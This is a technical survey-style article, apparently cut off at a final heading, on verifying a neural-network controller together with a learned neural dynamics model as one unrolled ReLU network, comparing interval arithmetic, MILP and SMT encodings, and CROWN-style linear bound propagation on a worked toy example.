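# Verifying a neural controller and a neural dynamics model as one network

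## How a controller and a learned plant become one network

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Much of the field developed around networks in isolation, such as image classifiers. A neural controller is harder to verify because it works in a loop. It reads the state of a physical system, called the plant, and outputs an action, which changes the state that the controller reads next. Any looseness in a bound on the action therefore carries over into the bound on the next state. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, describes this compounding as a fundamental challenge of closed-loop verification.

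A proof about the loop also needs a mathematical model of the plant, which engineers usually derive from the equations of motion. For some plants, such as soft robots or actuators with friction, accurate equations are hard to obtain but measurements are plentiful. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) give this as their reason for using a trained network as the plant model in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*. The controller and the plant model are then both networks, and connecting them in sequence makes a single network, so one can apply a verifier built for networks to the whole loop.

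Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) described an early general form of the problem in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, in which a neural agent acts on an environment that updates its state in response. They knew of no earlier method that gave guarantees for such loops. Their environment could be any function that mixed-integer linear constraints can express, which includes hand-written rules as well as the networks discussed here.

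### The four maps

Let x be the state, a vector of n real numbers such as positions and velocities, and let u be the action. The controller network π maps a state to an action, u = π(x). The dynamics network F maps a state and an action to the predicted next state. Substituting π into F gives the step network

G(x) = F(x, π(x)),

which covers one time step of the closed loop. Joining K copies of G end to end gives the unrolled network, which maps the initial state to the state after K steps. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, build exactly this composition, with F a network whose weights the verifier can read. They motivate it with a drone that needs 50 steps to fly past a series of obstacles.

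The state enters G twice, once through the controller and once directly into F. The direct route is a skip connection, a path that carries a value past some layers unchanged. Much of what follows depends on this connection.

### Why the result is still a ReLU network

Most of the work covered here uses the ReLU activation, max(0, z). A ReLU network alternates affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) with ReLUs. The function it computes is continuous and piecewise linear, meaning that finitely many polyhedra cover the input space and the function is affine on each. The step network stays in this class because the class is closed under composition, addition and affine maps. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) proves each of these three closure properties in a few lines.

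Composition works because the last layer of one network and the first layer of the next are both affine, so they collapse into a single layer:

W₂(W₁z + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)z + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

*Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (2022) gives an algorithm for composing two networks. If they have l₁ and l₂ layers, the resulting network has l₁ + l₂ − 1 layers, and its number of hidden neurons is the sum of theirs. If a step network has L hidden layers and s hidden neurons, composing K copies of it gives a network with KL hidden layers and Ks hidden neurons.

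Two networks of equal depth can be added by placing them side by side and summing their outputs in the last layer. An affine map T becomes a ReLU network through the identity T(x) = ReLU(T(x)) − ReLU(−T(x)), which uses two neurons per output. The map that returns x unchanged is also affine, so a plain layered network can include a skip connection in this way. *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) uses this construction in its proofs: an affine map duplicates x, one copy enters a subnetwork, and extra width carries the other copy alongside. If the state has a lower bound ℓ, one neuron per coordinate is enough, since ReLU(x − ℓ) + ℓ = x. Some verifiers do not need this construction. The one described by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* accepts any computation graph, meaning a diagram of elementary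 operations with arrows for the values that pass between them, so a skip connection is represented by another arrow.

The same rules cover several features of practical models. A dynamics network often predicts the change in the state, and a skip connection carries x forward to be added to that change. Dai and colleagues clamp the controller's output to the actuator's limits, which takes two ReLUs per action: lo + ReLU(z − lo) − ReLU(z − up). They also use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a constant c between 0 and 1 instead of outputting zero. A leaky ReLU equals ReLU(z) − c·ReLU(−z). A sine, or a product of state and action, has no exact ReLU form.

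The joined function is still piecewise linear, but it can have more pieces than either of its parts. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that composing two piecewise-linear functions can create a new piece wherever the inner function's value crosses a break point of the outer one. Arora and colleagues give an example in which composing a function of three pieces with a function of two produces six. The number of neurons in an unrolled network therefore grows in proportion to K, while the number of linear pieces may, but need not, multiply at every step.

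### A running example

The example used throughout has one state, one action and an initial state x in [−1, 1]:

π(x) = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

F(x, u) = ReLU(x + u) − 0.5 ReLU(−x − u)

This example is small enough to solve by hand. The controller reduces to π(x) = −0.5x. The dynamics network is a leaky ReLU applied to x + u, with slope 1 above zero and 0.5 below. The combined network is therefore G(x) = 0.5x for positive x and 0.25x for negative x. The exact range of the next state is [−0.25, 0.5], and the exact range after two steps is [−0.0625, 0.25]. Every trajectory shrinks towards zero, and the unrolled network has two linear pieces however many copies it contains.

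The property to prove is that x is at most 0.6 after one step, which is true with a margin of 0.1. The toy network is useful because we can read the true answer directly from it, as nobody can with a network of realistic size, and compare that answer with each method's result.

### What there is to prove

The reachable set at step k contains every state the loop can occupy at that step, given the set of initial states. An avoid property requires that no reachable set up to step K touches an unsafe region. A reach property requires that the loop ends up in a goal region. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses the temporal logic terms for these requirements, safety and guarantee respectively. The bound of 0.6 is an avoid property with a one-step horizon, and its unsafe region is everything above 0.6.

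Invariance and stability are properties over an infinite horizon. A set S is invariant if G maps every state in S back into S, so a loop that starts in S never leaves it. In the example, [−1, 1] is invariant because G maps it into [−0.25, 0.5]. Stability means that the state converges to an equilibrium x\*. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at x\*, positive everywhere else, and decreases at each step. Dai and colleagues require V to decrease by at least a fixed fraction, V(G(x)) − V(x) ≤ −εV(x), on a region where V stays below some level, which gives exponential convergence from every state in that region. In the example, V(x) = |x| works with ε = 0.5.

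One can often add the property itself to the network. |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so V(G(x)) − V(x) is the output of a slightly larger ReLU network, and verification means checking that this output has the right sign over a region. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) treats an invariance condition as a single ReLU network in this way whenever the dynamics and the policy are both piecewise linear. Any proof obtained in these ways is about the model, and Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, caution that safety in their learned model does not guarantee safety in the real world.

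A verifier such as the one Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Many sound methods compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state but may also contain states the loop never visits. If the over-approximation doesn't overlap the unsafe region, the reachable set doesn't either. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the loop may never visit the states in the overlap.

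Much of the difficulty comes from unstable neurons. A ReLU is unstable if the bounds on its input allow both signs, so a verifier must either relax it or split it into two cases. If the bounds allow only one sign, the ReLU is either the identity or zero. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) gives a small example in which x₁ and x₂ are both in [0, 1], so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) equals x₁ + x₂ and needs no case split. In the running example, all four ReLUs are unstable over [−1, 1].

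### Losing the link between state and action

One way to bound the next state is to analyze the controller and the plant one after the other. A network verifier bounds the controller's action, and a separate calculation then uses the ranges of states and actions to bound the plant's output. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) similarly combines bounds on the dynamics with bounds on the network's outputs, and obtains guarantees for an aircraft collision avoidance problem. The approach is sound, and it keeps the verifier's task simple because the verifier never has to handle the plant.

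Interval arithmetic fails in the running example. With x in [−1, 1], the action u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and this bound is exact. Adding the two intervals puts x + u in [−1.5, 1.5], which F maps to a next state in [−0.75, 1.5]. The upper end comes from pairing x = 1 with u = 0.5, but the controller outputs −0.5 at x = 1 and outputs 0.5 only at x = −1. Interval arithmetic does not track which action belongs to which state, so it includes pairs that never occur. The upper bound of 1.5 is too loose to prove the limit of 0.6, and the proof of invariance also fails because [−0.75, 1.5] does not fit inside [−1, 1].

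| Step | Exact range of x | Each part bounded separately by intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
| 2 | [−0.0625, 0.25] | [−0.75, 1.875] |
| 3 | [−0.015625, 0.125] | [−0.84375, 2.25] |

The exact upper limit halves at each step. The interval bounds instead grow, eventually by about 18 per cent a step, so they make a stable loop look unstable.

Loose bounds also make some neurons count as unstable when tighter bounds would show they are stable. Suppose the initial set is [0.2, 1]. The action then lies in [−0.5, −0.1]. Adding the intervals for x and u gives [−0.3, 0.9] for x + u, so both ReLUs in the dynamics network count as unstable. But x + u = 0.5x, which is at least 0.1, so neither ReLU needs a case split.

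Cutting the initial set into small cells helps because a small cell leaves less room for false pairs. Ten cells of width 0.2 are enough to prove the limit of 0.6 with separate intervals. But a similar grid over six state variables has a million cells.

The other remedy is to join the networks before computing any bounds, which keeps the link between state and action. The controller's two hidden neurons are a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). The state is a − b and the action is −0.5a + 0.5b, so the merged affine layer computes x + u = 0.5a − 0.5b, and the cancellation happens in the weights before interval arithmetic is applied. With a and b each in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 0.5] for the sum and [−0.25, 0.5] for the next state, which is exact.

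This is a lucky case, however. The general construction would give the skip connection its own pair of neurons, c = ReLU(x) and d = ReLU(−x). The network would compute the same function, but the sum would be c − d − 0.5a + 0.5b. Interval arithmetic treats the four neurons as independent, so it gives [−0.75, 1.5] again. Joining the networks makes the link between state and action available, but the bounding method still has to track how each neuron depends on x to use it.

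Cai and colleagues measured the effect on a larger system, an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images, with a generative network in place of the camera. To measure the loss within a single control period, which they call one-step error, they divided the state space into a grid and counted the cells that the aircraft might occupy one step after leaving a given cell. Bounding the controller and the dynamics separately gave 18 cells, while an analysis that preserved the dependence of action on state gave 13. Not all of the difference comes from restoring that dependence, because their method also replaced boxes with more flexible shapes. The aircraft's dynamics were also equations rather than a network, but the improvement is in the same direction as in the toy example.

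Four kinds of tools work on the joined network: mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) and satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers; linear bound propagation with branch and bound, as in α,β-CROWN; set propagation, as in nnenum and NNV, which use star sets; and one-step certificates, such as Lyapunov and barrier functions.

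## Exact encodings with integer programs and SMT solvers

Interval arithmetic could not settle whether the limit in the running example holds, but an exact method can. The user writes constraints whose solutions are exactly the model's trajectories, adds the constraint that the final state is unsafe, and passes them all to a solver. If the constraints have no solution, no trajectory ends in an unsafe state. If they have one, it specifies the initial state and every action, so an engineer can replay it as a counterexample.

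If the limit in the running example were 0.4 instead of 0.6, a solver would return a counterexample such as x = 1, action −0.5, next state 0.5. The interval bound of 1.5 is inconclusive for both limits, although the system satisfies the limit of 0.6 and violates the limit of 0.4.

The usual exact tool for ReLU networks is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Its main practical advantage, which *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) points out, is that standard software solves such programs to global optimality.

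### Turning a ReLU into linear constraints

The function y = max(0, z) is not linear, but each of its two halves is. A binary variable δ can choose between them, with δ = 1 for the active half, where y = z, and δ = 0 for the inactive half, where y = 0. Suppose that z lies between known bounds l and h, with l negative and h positive. Four constraints are enough:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ hδ

y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

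The first two constraints always hold, because a maximum is at least as large as each of its arguments. The other two bound y from above, depending on δ. With δ = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. The third becomes y ≤ h, which already holds because z is at most h. With δ = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the last becomes y ≤ z − l, which permits y = 0 because z is at least l. The solver can set δ = 1 only when z ≥ 0, since y = z and y ≥ 0, and δ = 0 only when z ≤ 0, since y = 0 and y ≥ z.

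This is the big-M encoding, which needs no binary variable for a stable neuron. The name comes from versions that use one large constant M in place of both h and −l, as Akintunde and colleagues do. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) uses separate lower and upper bounds for each neuron.

### The program for K steps

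A K-step program has one copy of these constraints for each time step:

- x₀ lies in the initial set.
- For k = 0, …, K − 1: uₖ = π(xₖ) and xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ, uₖ), with four constraints for each unstable ReLU.
- x_K lies in the unsafe region.

One can also drop the last line and maximize a coordinate of x_K to get the exact upper end of that coordinate's range. To prove that the loop avoids the unsafe region at every step, one solves the program for each horizon from 1 to K.

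All copies use the same weights, but each needs its own variables, including binaries, because a neuron may be active at one step and inactive at the next. The state variable xₖ₊₁ connects consecutive copies, as the output of one and the input of the next. Within each copy, xₖ appears in the constraints of both the controller and the dynamics network, so a constraint program needs no extra neurons for the skip connection and keeps the link between state and action. The false pair x = 1, u = 0.5 from the interval calculation violates the controller's constraints.

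Schwan and colleagues prove that if two functions have exact MILP encodings, their composition has one too. They do this by setting one function's output variable equal to the other's input variable. Akintunde and colleagues prove exactness for the whole loop by showing that their n-step program has a solution if and only if some initial state reaches the target set in exactly n steps.

### Why the bounds matter

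The encoding is correct for any valid l and h, but their values strongly affect how long it takes to solve. A MILP solver first relaxes the binaries, letting each δ take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. If the relaxed maximum is below the limit, the proof is finished and the solver does not need to try every setting of the binaries. Otherwise, it fixes one binary to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the calculation for each case.

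Eliminating δ from the relaxed constraints leaves one upper limit on the neuron:

y ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (h, h). Wider bounds raise the line and let the relaxed neuron output values far above its true output.

In the running example, the next state is p − 0.5q, where p = ReLU(z), q = ReLU(−z) and z = x + u. Interval arithmetic gives z in [−1.5, 1.5], so the relaxed upper limit on p is p ≤ 0.5z + 0.75. Under the controller's relaxed constraints, z is at most 0.5, which it reaches at x = 1. At that point p can be as large as 1.0 while q is zero, so the relaxed program gives a maximum next state of 1.0. This is tighter than the interval result of 1.5, but it does not prove the limit of 0.6.

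The solver then has to split on p. If p is active, it equals z, which is at most 0.5. If p is inactive, the next state is at most zero. Both cases satisfy the limit, so a single split completes the proof.

Bound tightening avoids the split. Before the full program is built, it solves two small linear programs that maximize and minimize z subject to the controller's relaxed constraints. This gives z in [−0.5, 0.5]. The limit on p becomes p ≤ 0.5z + 0.25, and the relaxed maximum of the next state falls to its true value, 0.5. Doing the same for a second copy of the step network gives 0.25, which is also exact.

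| Bounds on the ReLU inputs | Relaxed maximum after 1 step | Relaxed maximum after 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.0 | 1.16 |
| Tightened by linear programs | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| True maximum | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An unnecessarily large constant loosens the relaxation much more. With M = 100 for the two neurons of the dynamics network, the relaxed maximum after one step would be 50.25. Large constants also cause numerical trouble, because solvers accept a binary that is within a small tolerance of 0 or 1. If h is a million and the solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as zero, a neuron that should be inactive can output 10. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that rounding in the solver could in theory produce invalid results, though they saw no such case in their experiments. The encoding is therefore mathematically exact, but the result of a particular run also depends on the solver's arithmetic.

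Tightening requires solving two linear programs per neuron, and the later copies can be tightened only after the earlier ones. Schwan and colleagues list interval arithmetic and zonotopes (a family of symmetric polytopes) as alternatives to linear programs. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) examines how to pass bounds through both network layers and linear plant dynamics, which a multi-step program requires. Even with perfect bounds on each neuron, the relaxation is usually not exact. Schwan and colleagues note that the relaxed constraints describe a larger set than the convex hull of the network's true inputs and outputs, and that extra inequalities, called cuts, can remove part of the difference. The relaxation in the running example is exact without cuts because the example is so small.

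### Splitting cases with an SMT solver

SMT solvers treat the two linear pieces of a ReLU as logical cases and need no binary variables. Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the best-known solver for ReLU networks, in 2017, and Marabou is its successor.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It represents the input z and output y of each ReLU neuron as separate variables and at first ignores the requirement that y = max(0, z). The simplex method finds values that satisfy the linear constraints. If these values violate y = max(0, z) for some neuron, the solver changes z or y to repair it and continues. Repairing one neuron can break another, so the repairs may repeat indefinitely. The solver therefore splits a neuron into two cases, but only after that neuron has needed too many repairs. One case has z ≥ 0 and y = z, and the other has z ≤ 0 and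 y = 0.

To prove the limit of 0.6 in the running example, the solver looks for an x in [−1, 1] whose next state is above 0.6. With four ReLUs there are 16 combinations of active and inactive, but three cases are enough:

- If p is inactive, the next state cannot be positive.
- If p is active and ReLU(x) is active, then x ≥ 0. This makes ReLU(−x) zero, so x + u = 0.5x, which is at most 0.5.
- If p is active and ReLU(x) is inactive, then x ≤ 0 and x + u = 0.5x, which is at most zero.

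No case reaches 0.6, so the limit holds. Splitting ReLU(x) also settled ReLU(−x), and q never mattered. Shortcuts like these let a solver finish long before it has examined every combination.

A query over k steps contains k copies of both networks, linked through the shared states as in the MILP. Each copy adds its own neurons to split. A split in an early copy narrows the range of states that enter later copies, which may fix some of their neurons without further splits.

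An SMT solver answers yes or no, whereas a MILP solver can also maximize. To find the range of an output with Reluplex, one therefore has to run it repeatedly inside a binary search. Dutta, Kushner and colleagues compared Reluplex, used this way, with their own tool, *Sherlock*. Reluplex finished on 6 of 16 networks and took 95 minutes on the slowest of those, against a few seconds for Sherlock. The comparison favors Sherlock, which was built to compute ranges, and is weaker evidence about yes-or-no queries.

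### A pendulum as a multi-step program

Akintunde and colleagues tested their encoding on a pendulum that a neural agent tries to hold upright. The equations of motion contain sines, so they trained ReLU networks to approximate the sine and cosine and combined these with the linear parts of the equations. They found this easier than training a single network for the whole environment. One step of the loop needed 246 binary variables, and Gurobi, a commercial solver, solved single-step queries in about 50 milliseconds.

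One query concerned a pendulum that leans left and is already moving left. The question was whether its leftward speed could grow to 0.20 within one step. The solver found a trajectory in which the agent applied a small torque to the left and made matters worse. The mirror-image query had no solution, so the controller treats the two sides differently. Akintunde and colleagues suggest biased training data as a possible cause and propose using such traces to produce more training examples. Bounds alone could not have supplied this diagnosis. (The starting angle they print, −0.049, lies outside the initial range they print, −π/8 to −π/16, so one of the two is probably a misprint.)

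They also checked whether the pendulum could still be leaning by more than a small angle after n steps. For short horizons it could, and the traces showed the agent pushing in the right direction but running out of time. For longer horizons the agent always brought the pendulum within the angle. Solving took 0.06 seconds for one step and between 77 and 150 seconds for eight, while the program grew only eightfold.

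These answers are complete only for a fixed number of steps. For an unlimited horizon, Akintunde and colleagues propose adding steps until no new states appear, but for some loops that never happens. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues later proved in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020) that reachability is undecidable if the environment may respond in several ways to the same action. They also proved that a class of properties with a bounded horizon remains decidable.

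### Exact queries with approximate sets

Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks*, studied a feedback loop in which both the plant and the controller are neural networks from the start. They simulated benchmark systems with two to four state variables, trained a dynamics network on the data, trained a controller against that network, and verified the two together.

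The exact reachable set of such a loop is a union of polyhedra whose number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Dutta and colleagues replace it with one template polyhedron, whose face directions the user fixes in advance. For each direction c, the solver maximizes and minimizes c·x over all next states x, and the two results place a pair of opposite faces. The solver finds these values to within a tolerance, but the polyhedron over-approximates the true set because it fills in any hollows.

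The tool Sherlock answers each query by alternating between two searches. To maximize an output, it starts from a random input and follows the gradient until it makes no further progress. It then calls a MILP solver to look for an input whose output exceeds the current value by at least a tolerance ε. If there is none, the current value plus ε is a valid upper bound. If there is one, the gradient search resumes from that input. The gradient search makes most of the progress and takes less computation than the MILP solver.

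Dutta and colleagues state that after i steps the bounds are within iε of the best possible. This does not hold for every loop, because each step after the first starts from a set that is already slightly too large. If a loop doubles its state, an excess of ε after one step becomes 2ε in the next, which adds another ε for a total of 3ε. Joining k copies of the loop and solving one query over all of them adds the tolerance only once and avoids approximating the sets in between. Dutta and colleagues offer such multi-step queries, which they call acceleration.

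They verified seven benchmarks. Computing the reachable sets took between 7.5 seconds and 63 minutes, and proving that the loop stays in its target set took between 2.8 seconds and 112 minutes. The slowest of these proofs was for 16 joined copies of a step network with 425 hidden neurons. The method's developers say it lacks a way to turn a failed proof into new test cases for training.

The timings that Dutta, Kushner and colleagues published for Sherlock show what longer queries cost. They do not describe the networks as unrolled loops, but five of the neuron counts match one to five copies of a step network from the seven benchmarks, if each join adds three neurons to carry the state. On that reading, the single-core times to bound the output were:

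| Copies | Neurons | Sherlock | One large MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 762 | 38 s | 56 s |
| 2 | 1,527 | 56 s | 131 s |
| 3 | 2,292 | 8 min | 1 h 1 min |
| 4 | 3,057 | 1 h 7 min | 15 h |
| 5 | 3,822 | 5 h 57 min | timed out |

Size alone does not determine the solving time, however. The largest network in the same comparison has 6,845 neurons, the same size as the 16 joined copies just mentioned. Sherlock bounded it in three and a half minutes without branching, although the large MILP timed out. Long horizons are feasible when the relaxation is tight enough to settle most neurons, but it is hard to know in advance whether it will be for a given loop.

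### From a few steps to all later steps

A program covering finitely many steps can sometimes prove a property over an infinite horizon. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, use a linear plant, so only the controller adds binary variables. They solve a one-step program to show that the initial set is invariant, then a six-step program to show that every trajectory has entered a small region around the equilibrium. Within that region, no ReLU input in the controller changes sign, so the closed loop is a linear system and its convergence follows from standard theory. Their example has two states and a controller with ten hidden neurons.

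The same argument works for a ReLU dynamics network if the equilibrium lies inside one linear piece of the step network. In the running example, the equilibrium is at x = 0, where the slope changes from 0.25 to 0.5, so the condition fails and a proof must cover both pieces. With more states, many pieces may meet at the equilibrium. The alternative is to encode a Lyapunov condition as a MILP over a single step.

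### Choosing actions with an exact dynamics network

*Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wei and Liu, 2021) uses the same encoding for control instead of verification. In place of a controller network, a MILP solver chooses the action at every time step that brings the predicted next state closest to a reference, subject to a safety constraint. The current state is a known point, so only the action varies, which makes the problem easier than verifying a loop over a whole set of states.

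On a simulated vehicle with four states and two actions, and without the safety constraint, the solver tracked the reference with an error below 10⁻⁸. Choosing the best of 100,000 random actions took longer and left an error of 0.012. A general nonlinear solver was fast but got stuck in poor local solutions, with errors near 1.9. This shows the advantage of finding a global optimum on a dynamics network, where following gradients can lead to a poor solution.

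Wei and Liu also varied the network's size. A model with one hidden layer of 300 ReLUs took 0.70 seconds per step, while a deeper model with half as many neurons, in three layers of 50, took 0.88. A model with three layers of 100 exceeded their two-second limit. The deeper models also predicted the vehicle more accurately, so choosing a shallow network to speed up the solver reduces accuracy. Unrolling a loop adds depth at every step, so these results are discouraging for long horizons. Later work has continued with single-step and tracking problems. *System-level Safety Guard* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a MILP to track a trajectory through an uncertain dynamics network and tests the method on simulated robot navigation.

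### How far exact solving reaches now

The timings above come from 2018 to 2021, and current solvers and computers should be faster. In those results, exact verification of a loop with two networks could handle a few hundred ReLUs per step over a handful of steps, with longer horizons possible in favorable cases. Recent authors still regard size as the obstacle. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) says that many researchers choose sound but incomplete verifiers because of computational limits. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write that MILP encodings do not scale to large networks and cannot be used for controllers whose activations have no exact encoding.

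That assessment covers tools such as OVERTVerify and OvertPoly, which approximate a plant's equations with piecewise-linear functions before calling a MILP solver. A ReLU dynamics network doesn't need this approximation, but it adds its own binary variables, so there is little reason to expect it to avoid the same limit.

Exact solving remains sensible for a small loop, a one-step property, or a region where faster bounding methods have returned "unknown" and the user needs a proof or a counterexample. For larger loops, Akinwande and colleagues keep the case splits but replace the MILP solver with linear bounds on each case, which a graphics processor can compute for many cases in parallel. They report significant improvements over earlier solvers.

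## Linear bounds through the unrolled network

Linear bound propagation encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and combines these lines into one linear bound on the network's output. The bound is sound but may be loose. The computation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of small regions at once, which MILP and SMT solvers cannot do. Li and colleagues point out two further advantages for control. The method accepts any computation graph whose operations it can enclose between lines, so the user can write the whole loop as ordinary PyTorch code. The bounds are also differentiable, so the user can train a controller to make them tighter.

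Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced the basic method, CROWN, in 2018. α-CROWN adds adjustable slopes to it, and β-CROWN adds case splits. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all three with branch and bound.

### Two lines for each ReLU

Suppose the input z of an unstable ReLU lies between l and h. The upper line is the one from the relaxed MILP:

y ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

The lower line passes through the origin, with any slope α from 0 to 1:

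y ≥ αz

A slope of 0 gives y ≥ 0 and a slope of 1 gives y ≥ z. The relaxed MILP imposes both constraints, so a solver must find the best point that satisfies them. CROWN uses only one lower line per neuron, so it can replace the solver with substitution.

### Substituting backward to the initial state

To bound an output from above, CROWN writes it as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons. It replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is a linear expression in the inputs of those ReLUs. These inputs are affine functions of the previous layer, so CROWN can substitute them without any loss. It repeats both substitutions, layer by layer and time step by time step, until only the initial state remains:

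output ≤ A·x₀ + c for every x₀ in the initial box

The right-hand side reaches its maximum at the corner of the box where each coordinate is at its upper limit if its coefficient in A is positive and at its lower limit if the coefficient is negative. A lower bound works the same way with the two kinds of line exchanged.

The state reaches the dynamics network both directly and through the controller. CROWN adds the coefficients from the two routes before it evaluates the bound, so opposing effects can cancel. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) used CROWN's linear bounds this way for a neural controller with a known linear plant, to avoid state-action pairs that separate bounds on the action allow but the controller never produces.

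In the running example, let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x) be the controller's neurons, so that z = x + u = x − 0.5a + 0.5b. Set every lower slope to 0. Over [−1, 1] the lines are

0 ≤ a ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

0 ≤ b ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

For an upper bound on z, the neuron a has a negative weight and takes its lower line, while b takes its upper line:

z ≤ x + 0.5(−0.5x + 0.5) = 0.75x + 0.25

This is at most 1. The matching lower bound is 0.75x − 0.25, which is at least −1, so z lies in [−1, 1]. That range supplies the lines for the dynamics network's neurons, p = ReLU(z) and q = ReLU(−z). The next state then satisfies

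p − 0.5q ≤ 0.5z + 0.5 ≤ 0.375x + 0.625

which is at most 1.0. The lower end works out at −0.5. The range [−0.5, 1.0] is tighter than the [−0.75, 1.5] from separate intervals, but it does not prove the limit of 0.6. Further steps do not help either. With these slopes the upper end stays at 1.0 for every horizon, although the true value halves at each step.

The lines for p and q depend on the range of z, so the calculation needed that range first. CROWN finds such intermediate bounds by running the same backward pass from each hidden layer, so each added layer needs its own pass through all the layers before it. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *BaB-ND* that the total time grows with the square of the number of layers, which matters for a network that gets deeper with every time step.

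### Adjusting the slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a verifier can search for better slopes without invalidating the proof. α-CROWN optimizes the slopes as parameters and can stop at any time with a valid bound.

If the slope α for ReLU(x) stays open in the example, the upper bound becomes

z ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25

Its maximum over the box is 1 − 0.5α, so the best slope is 1 and z is at most 0.5. A slope of 1 for ReLU(−x) gives a lower bound of −0.5. The range [−0.5, 0.5] is exact, and it lowers the upper line for p to 0.5z + 0.25. With a slope of 0 for q, the next state is at most

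0.5z + 0.25 ≤ 0.125x + 0.375 ≤ 0.5

The lower end becomes −0.25, so both ends are exact and the limit of 0.6 holds. The best slopes are 1 in the controller and 0 in the dynamics network, so no single slope would have worked for every neuron.

Much of the gain comes from the tighter range for z. A verifier that adjusts the slopes only in the final pass and keeps the old range of [−1, 1] for z gets [−0.375, 0.75] and still fails to prove the limit.

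| Method | Next state | State after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | [−0.75, 1.5] | [−0.75, 1.875] |
| CROWN, all lower slopes 0 | [−0.5, 1.0] | [−0.25, 1.0] |
| CROWN, slopes adjusted in every pass | [−0.25, 0.5] | [−0.0625, 0.25] |
| Exact range | [−0.25, 0.5] | [−0.0625, 0.25] |

The adjusted bounds match those from the tightened MILP relaxation, without solving a linear program. On a network of realistic size, the bounds are usually still somewhat loose even at the best slopes, so the verifier has to split the problem.

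### Splitting the initial box or a neuron

The simplest way to split is to cut the initial box in two and bound each half separately. Smaller boxes give narrower ranges for the ReLU inputs, which brings the bounding lines closer together and makes more neurons stable. In the example, a cut at x = 0 fixes the sign of all four ReLU inputs in each half, so the bounds on both halves are exact even with every adjustable slope at 0.

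With several state variables, the verifier must also choose which one to cut. It can cut the longest edge of the box. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each edge's length by the size of that variable's coefficient in the linear bound and cut the variable with the largest product, because a variable's wide range matters little if the output barely depends on that variable.

Input splitting suits an unrolled loop with few state variables. The initial state is the only free input, so a longer horizon adds neurons but no new input dimensions to split.

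The alternative is to split a neuron into its active and inactive cases, as an SMT solver does. Suppose the verifier splits ReLU(x) in the example and keeps all adjustable slopes at 0. In the inactive case a is zero, and the bound on z is again 0.75x + 0.25. Over the whole box its maximum is still 1.0, at x = 1, but that point does not belong to the inactive case, which requires x ≤ 0. β-CROWN uses this condition through a multiplier. Since −x cannot be negative here, adding β(−x) for any β ≥ 0 leaves a valid upper bound:

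z ≤ 0.75x + 0.25 − βx

In the inactive case, with β = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and z is at most 0.25. In the active case, a equals x, so z ≤ 0.25x + 0.25, which is at most 0.5. The next state is therefore at most 0.5 in both cases, and a single split proves the limit.

In this small example, the verifier could have cut the box instead, because the neuron's input is x itself. The condition on a neuron ten time steps later does not describe a box of initial states, so the verifier needs the Lagrange multiplier β, which it optimizes in the same way as the slopes. Li and colleagues note that neuron splits can make the method complete without cuts to the input. In practice, the user sets a time limit, and the verifier returns "unknown" if time runs out.

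For control problems, verifiers usually start with the steps that need the least computation. The verifier first uses a gradient search to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it runs one bounding pass, which may complete the proof. If the proof is still incomplete, the verifier splits the input box into smaller boxes and continues to look for counterexamples in them. It can therefore detect a violated property quickly, without the exhaustive search that a proof might need.

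### Writing the loop as one graph

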